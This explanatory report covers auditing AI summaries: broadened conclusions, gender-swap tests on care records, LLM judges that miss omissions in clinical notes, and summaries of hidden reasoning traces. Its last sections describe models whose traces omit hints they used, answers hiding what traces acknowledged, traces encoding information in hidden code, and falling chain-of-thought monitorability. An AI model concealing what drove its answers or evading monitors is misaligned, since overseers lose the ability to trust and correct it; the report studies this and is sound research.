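A summary can make a finding sound better established by broadening it, even if the source had no hedge to remove. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with their source abstracts and articles. They checked whether conclusions shifted from a stated number or group to a whole category, from past to present tense, or from findings to recommendations. For example, changing "participants who received the therapy improved" to "the therapy helps patients" extends a result about one sample to patients in general.

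Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained one, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. In another test, on full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The newest models in the study date from early 2025.

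These totals are net figures. Claude 2 produced 19 summaries with a broad conclusion, compared with 20 abstracts that had one, but it could have widened some conclusions and narrowed others. Peters and Chin-Yee therefore also counted the individual summaries that introduced a broad conclusion where the abstract had none. For ChatGPT-4o this share reached 61%, close to its largest net increase of 60 percentage points, so little cancelled out in that case.

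The researchers used the original text as the standard, which suits an audit of faithfulness. They didn't assess whether the evidence justified a broad conclusion, so a conclusion they classed as broad could still be true.

### Changing one detail of the source

In a swapped-attribute test, the auditor changes a detail of the source text that shouldn't affect the summary, such as a person's gender, and compares the summaries of the two versions. The auditor doesn't need to decide what the right tone would be. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied the test to care records of 617 older people from a London local authority.

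Llama 3 produced a gender-swapped version of each record. Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched and records in which gender could legitimately matter, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries.

Google's Gemma described women's needs less directly and often less seriously than men's. These extracts come from its summaries of paired records.

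| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "unable to access the community" | "able to manage her daily activities" |
| "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "independent and able to maintain her personal care" |

Gemma's summaries used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. A care manager who relied on these summaries might give a woman less help than a man with the same needs. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women. This shows how much models can vary, but both date from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

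To check whether Gemma had invented problems for men, Rickman also searched the summaries of all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses. The differences therefore came mainly from summaries that omitted or blurred women's problems.

The study gives another reason to be cautious about tone labels. Rickman first considered three sentiment tools but dropped one because it gave different scores to the original records and their gender-swapped versions. Scores from the other two had a correlation of only 0.09. One rated longer summaries as more positive, and the other rated them as more negative. Both rated Gemma's summaries as more positive about women, but only the comparison of wording showed that these "more positive" summaries played down illness.

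The test compares two summaries with each other, not with the source, so a model that softened everyone's needs equally would pass. Models can produce different summaries of the same text, so an auditor should summarise each version several times to see how much variation comes from chance.

Statistical tests can miss rare but serious differences. BART, an older model in the study, used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one statement that a woman makes unwise decisions could influence her care.

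### Prompts that try to preserve tone

Specific instructions to preserve certainty help somewhat. When Du and colleagues told the models to keep hedged statements hedged and add no interpretations, the share of reported conditions that kept their original level of certainty in the handover summaries rose from 43–46% to 56–63%.

When Belem and colleagues combined instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve certainty, the share of sentences with changed certainty in news rewriting fell from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty were then about equally common, so averaging them would have made the problem seem to have gone.

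General requests for accuracy are less reliable. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the number of medical summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to be unbiased and not to alter the sentiment, the rate of changed labels rose from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews and fell from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

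Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, doesn't reliably help either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But Belem and colleagues found more changes of certainty at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the additional changes increased certainty.

In *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025) tested five prompts on 60 news articles to see which best preserved moral framing, meaning language that presents conduct as right or wrong. The most successful prompt listed the article's morally charged words, identified by a separate model, and asked the summariser to keep as many as possible. Media experts rated its summaries 3.96 out of 5 on average for preserving the framing, compared with 2.83 for a plain request and 3.46 for a request to preserve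 moral framing.

This approach can also add moral framing that the article didn't contain. When the summariser had to identify the charged words itself, 23% of the experts' comments on its summaries concerned such additions. Llama 3 70B kept about 10 charged words per summary with a list compiled by human annotators and 8.75 with the model-made list, but members of the public rated the two sets of summaries about equally.

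### When a neutral summary is better

Some readers don't want the source's tone. Suppose a resident writes to the council:

> You have ignored three warnings about this deathtrap of a bridge, and you should be ashamed of yourselves.

An officer responsible for repairs could use the summary "A resident says that the bridge is extremely dangerous and that the council has ignored three warnings." It leaves out the insult in the resident's letter but keeps the danger and the accusation. "A resident raised concerns about the bridge" would soften the letter, because it omits both. A councillor who wants to know how the public feels would also need to know that the letter was angry.

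An auditor should decide in advance whether the reader needs to know the writer's attitude, and should score how well the summary conveys it separately from how well it conveys the severity of the claims. Liscio and colleagues suggest giving readers both a neutral summary and one that keeps the source's framing, partly because keeping the framing can reinforce stereotypes.

### Whether summaries soften or harden

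The evidence mostly suggests that models raise the certainty of a claim more often than they lower it. In Belem and colleagues' single-sentence tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, for both scientific findings and X-ray sentences. In the provisional test on whole abstracts, all five models raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. The broadcasters' journalists also noticed over-confident answers about the news, but they didn't measure how common these were.

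Whether certainty rises or falls can depend on the task as well as the model. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered certainty in 31% of cases and raised it in 15%. When it paraphrased X-ray sentences, it raised certainty in 16% and lowered it in 3%. Llama 3.3 70B lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it. An auditor can't assume that a model cautious with one kind of text will be cautious with another.

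There is less evidence on severity, and it is more mixed. In the product reviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the summaries mainly toned down praise. In the interviews, many negative sources became neutral, but many neutral ones became negative. Gemma's care summaries show softening most clearly, but only for women relative to men.

None of these studies scored the same claims for both certainty and severity, so it is unknown how often a summary raises one and lowers the other in the same claim.

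## Whether an AI judge can find what a summary leaves out

Most automated methods for comparing a summary with its source check whether the source supports the summary, not how much of the source the summary covers. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) describe three common approaches in *Averaging Bias*. An entailment check estimates whether the source implies each sentence of the summary. A question-answering check generates questions, usually about the summary, and compares the answers found in the two texts. An atomic-claim check splits the summary into small claims and looks for evidence for each one.

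All three would pass a summary of the engineer's note that left out the corroded bearing, as long as everything in the summary was true. So would SummaC, which checks entailment, and AlignScore, which estimates how well the information in two texts matches. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) used both to measure faithfulness.

An LLM judge seems more promising because it can read both texts and look for anything missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues at Composo (2026) tested whether such a judge notices omissions they had planted in clinical notes. They published the study alongside their census of three AI scribes.

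### Building an answer key

To test a judge, researchers need notes that they know are missing a particular fact. Notes written by clinicians are the obvious answer key, but they may be unreliable. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes, from two public collections, with their transcripts. It found material discrepancies in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

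Missing facts were the most common problem. Some notes also dropped a hedge. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. These counts may be too high, because the checker was strict and the notes in one collection are short by design. Even so, the notes are too incomplete and inaccurate to serve as an answer key.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts:

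1. A model listed the facts in each transcript, with a supporting quotation for each, without seeing any note.
2. Three further AI checks looked for facts that the transcript didn't support, facts that didn't matter clinically, and information from outside the transcript.
3. A model corrected the clinician's note against the list, to produce a sound note.
4. The researchers removed one fact from a copy of the sound note. Models from two companies then checked that the fact was gone, that nothing else had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally.

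The researchers tested the first step on consultations they had written themselves. The model's lists contained 646 of the 650 facts that the researchers had recorded. The third step was less reliable, and 17 of the 98 corrected notes still failed the strictest check.

Removing a fact was difficult because 32% of the facts in the sound notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, 55 failed the checks. The final test set contains 293 notes with an omission. Of these, 150 contain no trace of the omitted fact, 86 contain a fragment of it, and 57 still state it in full elsewhere. Another 202 notes contain an addition or alteration. Each of the 495 flawed notes has a matching sound version.

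### Agreeing on severity

An auditor also needs to know which omissions matter, and models don't agree on this without guidance. When two successive versions of one model graded the same 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, they gave the same grade 66% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. Large gaps between raw agreement and kappa are common. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an audit of 21 AI judges in which raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

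Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three questions. An omission is critical if it would plausibly change what a clinician does, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it only weakens the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. With this rubric, agreement between two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. The researchers also changed the models and the details, which may explain some of the improvement.

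Two clinicians, one of them Fox, also used the rubric to grade separate sets of findings from the census, 32 findings in total. Their grades matched the existing ones on 25 findings and differed by one grade on the other seven.

### What the judges noticed

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers switched off its reasoning to reflect the cost and speed limits of evaluation in practice. They tested eight versions, one for each combination of three choices: whether to ask about support alone or completeness too, whether to request a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times.

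The main measure was how often the judge ranked a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, with a tie counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight versions scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions. In the version that did best on omissions, the judge gave the note with the omission a lower score in 43% of pairs and the same score in 41%, which gives about 63%.

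In practice an auditor has only one note and no sound version to compare it with, so the judge has to decide whether to flag it. The table shows four of the eight versions.

| Question and form of answer | Ranked correctly: added or altered | Ranked correctly: omission | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
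| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judge in the second row flags 40% of the notes that have an omission, but it also flags 32% of sound notes, so a flag is weak evidence that anything is missing. A vendor could report the 40% alone, but a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate of the same judge at the same setting.

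The notes with additions and alterations were made in an earlier round than most of the notes with omissions, which could have affected the comparison. But when the researchers kept only the omissions from the newer round, the gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly.

### Why rewording and voting did not help

An omission leaves nothing in the note to check, so the judge has to infer what should have been there. Fox and colleagues argue that rewording the question doesn't remove this difficulty. Rewording mostly changes how likely the judge is to flag any note, whether or not anything is missing. In the first two rows of the table, asking about completeness raised detection by 31 points and false alarms by 23.

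They also tried three wordings of the prompt for Composo's own production judge, which was originally instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%, while adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of sound notes under all three wordings.

Voting across repeated runs can cancel out random mistakes, but the judge gave the same verdict on the same note 93% of the time. Asking it eight times instead of once improved the ranking of omission pairs by one to five points.

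The researchers then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In their main experiment, no rewritten prompt did reliably better on notes GEPA hadn't seen. In an earlier trial, GEPA had produced a prompt that instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and check each one. The prompt helped little at first, perhaps because the judge had reasoning switched off and too short an answer limit to follow the instruction. With reasoning switched on and a longer limit, the judge using this prompt became one of the study's two working detectors.

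### Listing the facts and checking each one

The other detector is a fact-by-fact checker. One model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another removes weak or duplicate facts, leaving about 38, and grades the severity of the rest. A third looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent. The checker flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

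Fox and colleagues credit the idea to MED-OMIT, a 2023 method by Schumacher and colleagues that lists the facts in a medical conversation and weights omissions by importance. Lawyers' fact lists work similarly.

| | Fact-by-fact checker | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Sound notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
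| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but a reviewer then has to reread the whole note to find what is missing. The single prompt's figures come from a majority vote across three runs, while its cost is for one run.

How the checker combines its verdicts strongly affects how many omissions it finds. If it averaged them into a coverage score, one missing fact out of 38 would lower the score by less than three points. On a subset of the notes, sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission averaged 92.9%, so no threshold separated them well. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a threshold on the average found 7.6% of the notes with an omission, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6% using the same verdicts.

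Checking each fact separately also improved accuracy more than adding the list of facts to the judge's prompt. On the same subset, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of omission pairs correctly. It reached 63% when its prompt included the list but it still gave a single overall score. A simpler version of the fact-by-fact checker, which gave a verdict on each fact, reached 79%.

This checker might succeed because it copies the way the researchers built the answer key. To test this, they tried another fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, and it ranked 80% of the same pairs correctly. Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact checker and the best ordinary judge disagreed. Without knowing which had given which verdict, he agreed with the checker every time. This is encouraging, but he helped design the checker, and nobody outside the research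 team has reviewed its verdicts.

The checker's severity grades are less well supported. Fox graded ten of the flagged facts blind and called only one critical. After looking at the context, he called six critical. He considered all ten clinically material.

Neither detector replaces a check that the source supports each statement. The fact-by-fact checker's coverage score correctly ranked 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any fact from the note. The single prompt correctly ranked 98% of those pairs, but the reviewer can't tell from its output which kind of error it found.

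### What the rates mean for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 200 of which contain an omission. If the detectors perform as they did in the test, they would produce these results.

| | Fact-by-fact checker | Single prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 49 | 74 |
| Omissions missed | 151 | 126 |
| Sound notes wrongly flagged | 22 | 50 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 69% | 60% |

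The single prompt leaves 876 notes unflagged, and 126 of those contain an omission. A note that passes still has a 14% chance of being incomplete, compared with 20% before the check. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which notes to reread first, but not for confirming that a note is complete.

The number of false alarms is also uncertain, because the 6.2% rate comes from only 112 sound notes, of which the judge flagged 7. The 95% confidence interval is 3.1% to 12.3%, so the clinic could expect from 25 to 98 false alarms.

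An auditor who wants to know how common omissions are, and doesn't need to identify every one, can correct for both kinds of mistake:

Share with an omission = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the single prompt flags 124 of the 1,000 notes, or 12.4%. The corrected estimate is (12.4 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2), or 20%, which is the true rate. The formula works only if the detector's rates are the same on the clinic's notes as in the test.

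### When the fact appears elsewhere in the note

Both detectors fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. A note might leave a finding out of the examination section but mention it in the section on diagnosis. The fact-by-fact checker flagged none of the 57 such notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7%, which is about its false-alarm rate. When no trace of the fact remained, the single prompt flagged 53% of notes.

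Some auditors would call these cases misplaced text rather than omissions, because in 55 of the 61 that the researchers built, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest measuring coverage section by section, but they haven't tested this.

### On real notes the thresholds failed

The researchers also ran both detectors on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

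| | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Fact-by-fact checker | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 85.1% | 44.2% |

At these rates, the single prompt would find 170 of the clinic's 200 omissions but would also flag 354 of the 800 other notes. If the auditor applied the formula above with the original test rates, the estimate would be about 150%, which is impossible.

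Real notes leave out more than the artificial ones, which each had a single planted error. The fact-by-fact checker judged an average of 2.0 facts missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per note in the test. Some of the 174 notes may contain omissions that the census missed, so the false-alarm rates in the table are upper limits.

The single prompt relies on sound notes scoring exactly 10. More than 90% did in the test, but only 56% of the 174 real notes did. Lowering the threshold to flag only scores below 8 reduced detection to 32.2% and false alarms to 5.2%. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so an auditor needs to set the threshold separately for each product, using notes that people have already checked.

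The fact-by-fact checker did better at identifying which fact was missing. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes with a confirmed omission, and in 34 of those 45 it named a fact that matched the census's finding. The count of 34 is approximate because the researchers matched facts by overlapping words.

### Evidence from other models and tasks

The weakness also appears in a much simpler task. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2 out of 100. When the researchers inserted lines in poems instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5.

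In *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to the others, has nothing to connect to where a line is gone. When they put a visible marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. An auditor can't use this remedy, because placing the marker requires knowing what is missing. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a concern for anyone looking for one important omission. The project's website still lists models from 2025 at the top of its ranking, so the scores are out of date.

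*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar gap when models review lists of acceptable answers. Small models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was only about 1.5, before adjusting for false alarms. One larger model found more missing answers than the small ones, but it also proposed about five times as many additions to lists that were already complete.

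DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, tested AI judges on chatbots' answers to medical questions. They measured the chance that a judge would score a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a complete one. Across three models and several kinds of rubric, that chance ranged from 49% to 66%, and guessing would give 50%. Even with the judges' scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

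Better prompts didn't solve this problem either. With worked examples and an instruction to search for missing information, GPT-5 Mini flagged 84% of the incomplete answers in one dataset, up from 68%, but it became slightly worse at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time.

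A chatbot's answer has no source text to check it against, so the judge has to know what a good answer would contain. This may explain why checklists written by a model did no better than guessing in one of DeLucia and colleagues' datasets. A checklist for a transcript summary has a firmer basis because it can be drawn from the transcript itself.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when Fox and colleagues repeated two of their eight tests with it, but it was still worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. It correctly ranked 95% to 96% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 55% and 68% of the omission pairs. Asked for a single score, it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and 2.1% of sound notes, so a judge that gives single scores can still be of some use. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the improvement could come from the reasoning or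 from the model itself.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari (not the Asgari whose team annotated clinical notes), Ying and colleagues (2026) tested three more recent models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5. The models judged reports on security weaknesses in simulated computer systems, using an inventory of each system as the source. When the models were asked only for an overall verdict, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted weakness, Haiku passed 83% of them and Opus 75%. When given six specific checks written for each system, Sonnet caught every flawed report and passed 96% of the correct ones.

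Specific checks can't cover a weakness that their author didn't foresee. A rubric caught all the unforeseen omissions when it included a question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. When a model then revised this rubric, it deleted the question as too vague, and the catch rate fell to between 8% and 25%. An auditor who lets a model revise a rubric should therefore test the new version on known omissions before using it.

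Asgari and colleagues also show that overall accuracy can be high despite many false alarms. One rubric failed 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. Its accuracy would be 89% on a test set with 90% flawed reports, but 52% on a balanced set, hardly better than guessing.

### People as the standard of comparison

People miss omissions too, but perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. In another study Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of omissions. These rates come from different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether a person would do better than the two detectors on the same notes.

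People also label whole summaries less strictly than researchers often assume. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right. They had five AI judges check every sentence of the summaries in four public datasets and compared the results with the human labels.

If two of a summary's three sentences are sound, the strict rule gives the summary 0, while an average gives it 0.67. The human labels followed the average more closely than the strict rule for all five judges in two of the datasets, and for three of the five in the other two.

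The researchers then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the dataset. A human annotator reread 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The judges were fairly small models, but this review suggests that many of the disagreements came from mistakes in the human labels.

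Lenient human labels make it harder to choose an automatic checker. Developers often rank checkers by how well they agree with human labels, so a lenient checker can rank above a strict one. Yuan and Zhang found that AI judges rated summaries as more faithful than people did. If those people were too lenient themselves, the AI judges overrated the summaries by more than this comparison shows.

The labels in Zhang and colleagues' study cover whether the source supports what a summary says, so they don't show whether people are equally forgiving of omissions. An auditor can reduce the risk that reviewers excuse omissions by asking them to judge each listed fact separately instead of giving the whole summary one label.

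## What users see of a model's reasoning, and what is known about those summaries

In the audits described so far, auditors had the transcript, case file or recording, so they could look for what the summary had left out. A reasoning summary condenses a model's reasoning trace, which users of the leading commercial models can't read.

### What the companies show

The companies describe their practices most precisely in guides to their APIs, the interfaces that let other people's software use a model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, users of the Claude models never receive the raw trace. Developers can choose a summary or an empty field, which is the default on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The model that writes the summary is different from the one that did the reasoning. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas of the reasoning but gives no figures.

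OpenAI doesn't expose the raw trace through its API either. Developers can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Some OpenAI models use a concise summariser and others a detailed one, so two models' summaries may differ even if their reasoning was similar.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini users also get only a summary of the model's reasoning, which developers have to switch on. Google recommends studying these summaries when a model gives an unexpected answer. If a summary omitted the step that went wrong, the developer could look for the fault in the wrong place.

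Sometimes there is no summary. In its Japanese-language guide *Gemini の思考*, Google tells developers to expect some blocks of reasoning with an empty or missing summary. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report missing or blank summaries in coding tools that used GPT-5.6 models. An auditor should count these cases separately from omissions within a summary, because a blank field at least shows the reader that something is missing.

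Companies also withhold some content on purpose. When Anthropic removes part of the reasoning for safety, its API may return a marked block with no readable text. In the safety report (system card) for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI wrote that it had trained the summariser not to produce disallowed content. A summariser that works as intended will leave such content out, and the reader may see no sign that anything is missing.

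Several Claude models write progress updates between actions, which are short notes to the person watching rather than part of the reasoning. Anthropic summarises these notes too. When a developer requests summaries, the updates and the reasoning summaries arrive in the same form, so the developer can't tell them apart. The user is then reading one model's summary of another model's note, and each rewrite can make the text sound more certain.

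OpenAI and Google report the number of tokens in the full hidden trace, so developers can compare its length with the summary's. If a trace has 8,000 tokens and its summary has 200, the summary is 2.5% as long. That ratio doesn't show whether the summary left out a material claim or only repetition and abandoned attempts.

### Why OpenAI hid the trace, and what has changed

According to OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company hid the model's reasoning trace from users after weighing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning.

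OpenAI wanted to be able to read o1's reasoning traces for signs of behavior such as manipulating a user. It argued that such signs appear only if the model writes freely, so it could not train the trace to follow its policies or please users. A trace without that training might contain objectionable text, so OpenAI showed users a summary written by a model instead. It admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

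When o1 launched, developers paid for its reasoning tokens but could not see them in the API, which Willison complained about in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. They can now request summaries. Anyone can download and run gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, and read the raw trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's hosted models don't offer this.

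Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace, according to an older guide from Anthropic, and developers who needed full traces from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team. According to the Claude 4 system card, as quoted in the online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, only about 5% of traces were long enough to need summarising, and users saw the rest in full. The current guide states that no display setting returns a raw trace.

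Competition is still one reason for keeping reasoning secret. OpenAI now describes some of its restrictions on reasoning data as safeguards against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, and some of its newer models may refuse to reproduce their reasoning in the answer.

Monitoring has become harder since 2024. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decrease in how well monitors could use the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The British government's AI testing institute, AISI, also reviewed the model and, according to The Stack, found that it could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning, and that its raw reasoning was more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret. A fluent summary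 could hide this change in the raw reasoning from users.

### Who can read the full trace

The companies can read their own models' traces. OpenAI says it monitors the full traces of Astra and similar models during internal development and use. Errors in the displayed summaries therefore affect users and outside researchers more than they affect this monitoring.

A few outsiders also get access to raw traces. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received them from several developers for a pilot risk assessment, under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman cite this as a precedent for wider access. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces when this is proportionate to a specific safety question.

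### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" in two senses. A summary is faithful to a trace if it reports what the trace contains, and a trace is faithful to a model's computation if it reflects what led to the answer.

Suppose a council officer gives a model the engineer's note about the Mill Lane footbridge, asks whether the bridge can stay open, and adds that the mayor would prefer to avoid a closure. The model writes in its trace that the cables appear sound but nobody has checked the anchorages. If the summary says only that the cables are sound, it is unfaithful to the trace. An auditor with both texts could find the omission and the lost hedge.

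Suppose the mayor's preference changed the model's answer, but the trace never mentions the mayor. Even a perfect summary of that trace would give the officer a false account of how the model reached its answer. To detect this, an auditor would have to experiment on the model, for instance by removing the sentence about the mayor from the input and checking whether the answer changes, because comparing the summary with the trace would not reveal the problem.

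Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can fail to reflect the computation, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers test for this by adding something that sways the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.
- The model needs to write the trace to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the work it is doing. Researchers alter the trace and check whether performance falls as expected.
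- The trace carries information in a hidden code, such as a particular choice of words. Researchers reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance falls.

### Hints that traces leave out

In 2025, Anthropic published a test of whether models' reasoning traces mention the hints they use. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Among the cases where the researchers found that a model had used the hint, Claude's trace mentioned it in 25% and R1's in 39%.

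The models' traces often omitted more troubling hints too. When prompts included such hints, for example a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude's trace was faithful in 41% of cases and R1's in 19%. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic acknowledged that the test was somewhat contrived and covered only two companies' models. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On harder tasks, a model might be less able to leave out what influenced its answer.

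Newer results are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra's traces were less faithful in some scenarios than those of an earlier model. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, but less of it in the more powerful ones. The companies use different tests, so these results can't show whose traces are more faithful.

All of this evidence concerns the trace and the computation. It gives no information about how accurately a summariser condenses the trace.

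### The direct evidence on summaries

Very little published evidence compares the displayed summaries with the traces behind them. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared the two qualitatively and found that the hidden reasoning was more detailed. Any summary should be less detailed than its source, so the important question is how often the missing details are material.

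The companies' own evidence doesn't show whether their summaries soften or omit what the reasoning says. For o1-preview, OpenAI looked for cases in which the summary contained disallowed content but the answer didn't, and found them 0.06% of the time. That test can't detect a missing doubt, a softened warning or an omitted error. None of the three companies appears to have published figures on how much of the reasoning its summaries cover, or how often they soften it or make it sound more certain.

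### What answers leave out of the trace

The closest large study compares reasoning traces with final answers, not with summaries. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hints. In 10,506 of roughly 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the trace and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

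| Where the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of cases, the trace acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. An auditor measuring how often answers omit something in the trace would count only the 9,222 cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint. The answer omitted it in 5,820 of those, or 63%.

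The share of cases in which the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, although cut-off outputs may have raised the second figure slightly. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did. Across models, the share was 38.7% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 72.2% when it was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

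Searching for keywords is crude. A long trace could contain "source" or "pattern" for reasons unrelated to the hint, and an answer could acknowledge the hint in other words. Some models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint. These problems make it unsafe to compare Young's result, that 88% of traces mentioned the hint, with the much lower rates Anthropic found. Young cites his own earlier work, in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

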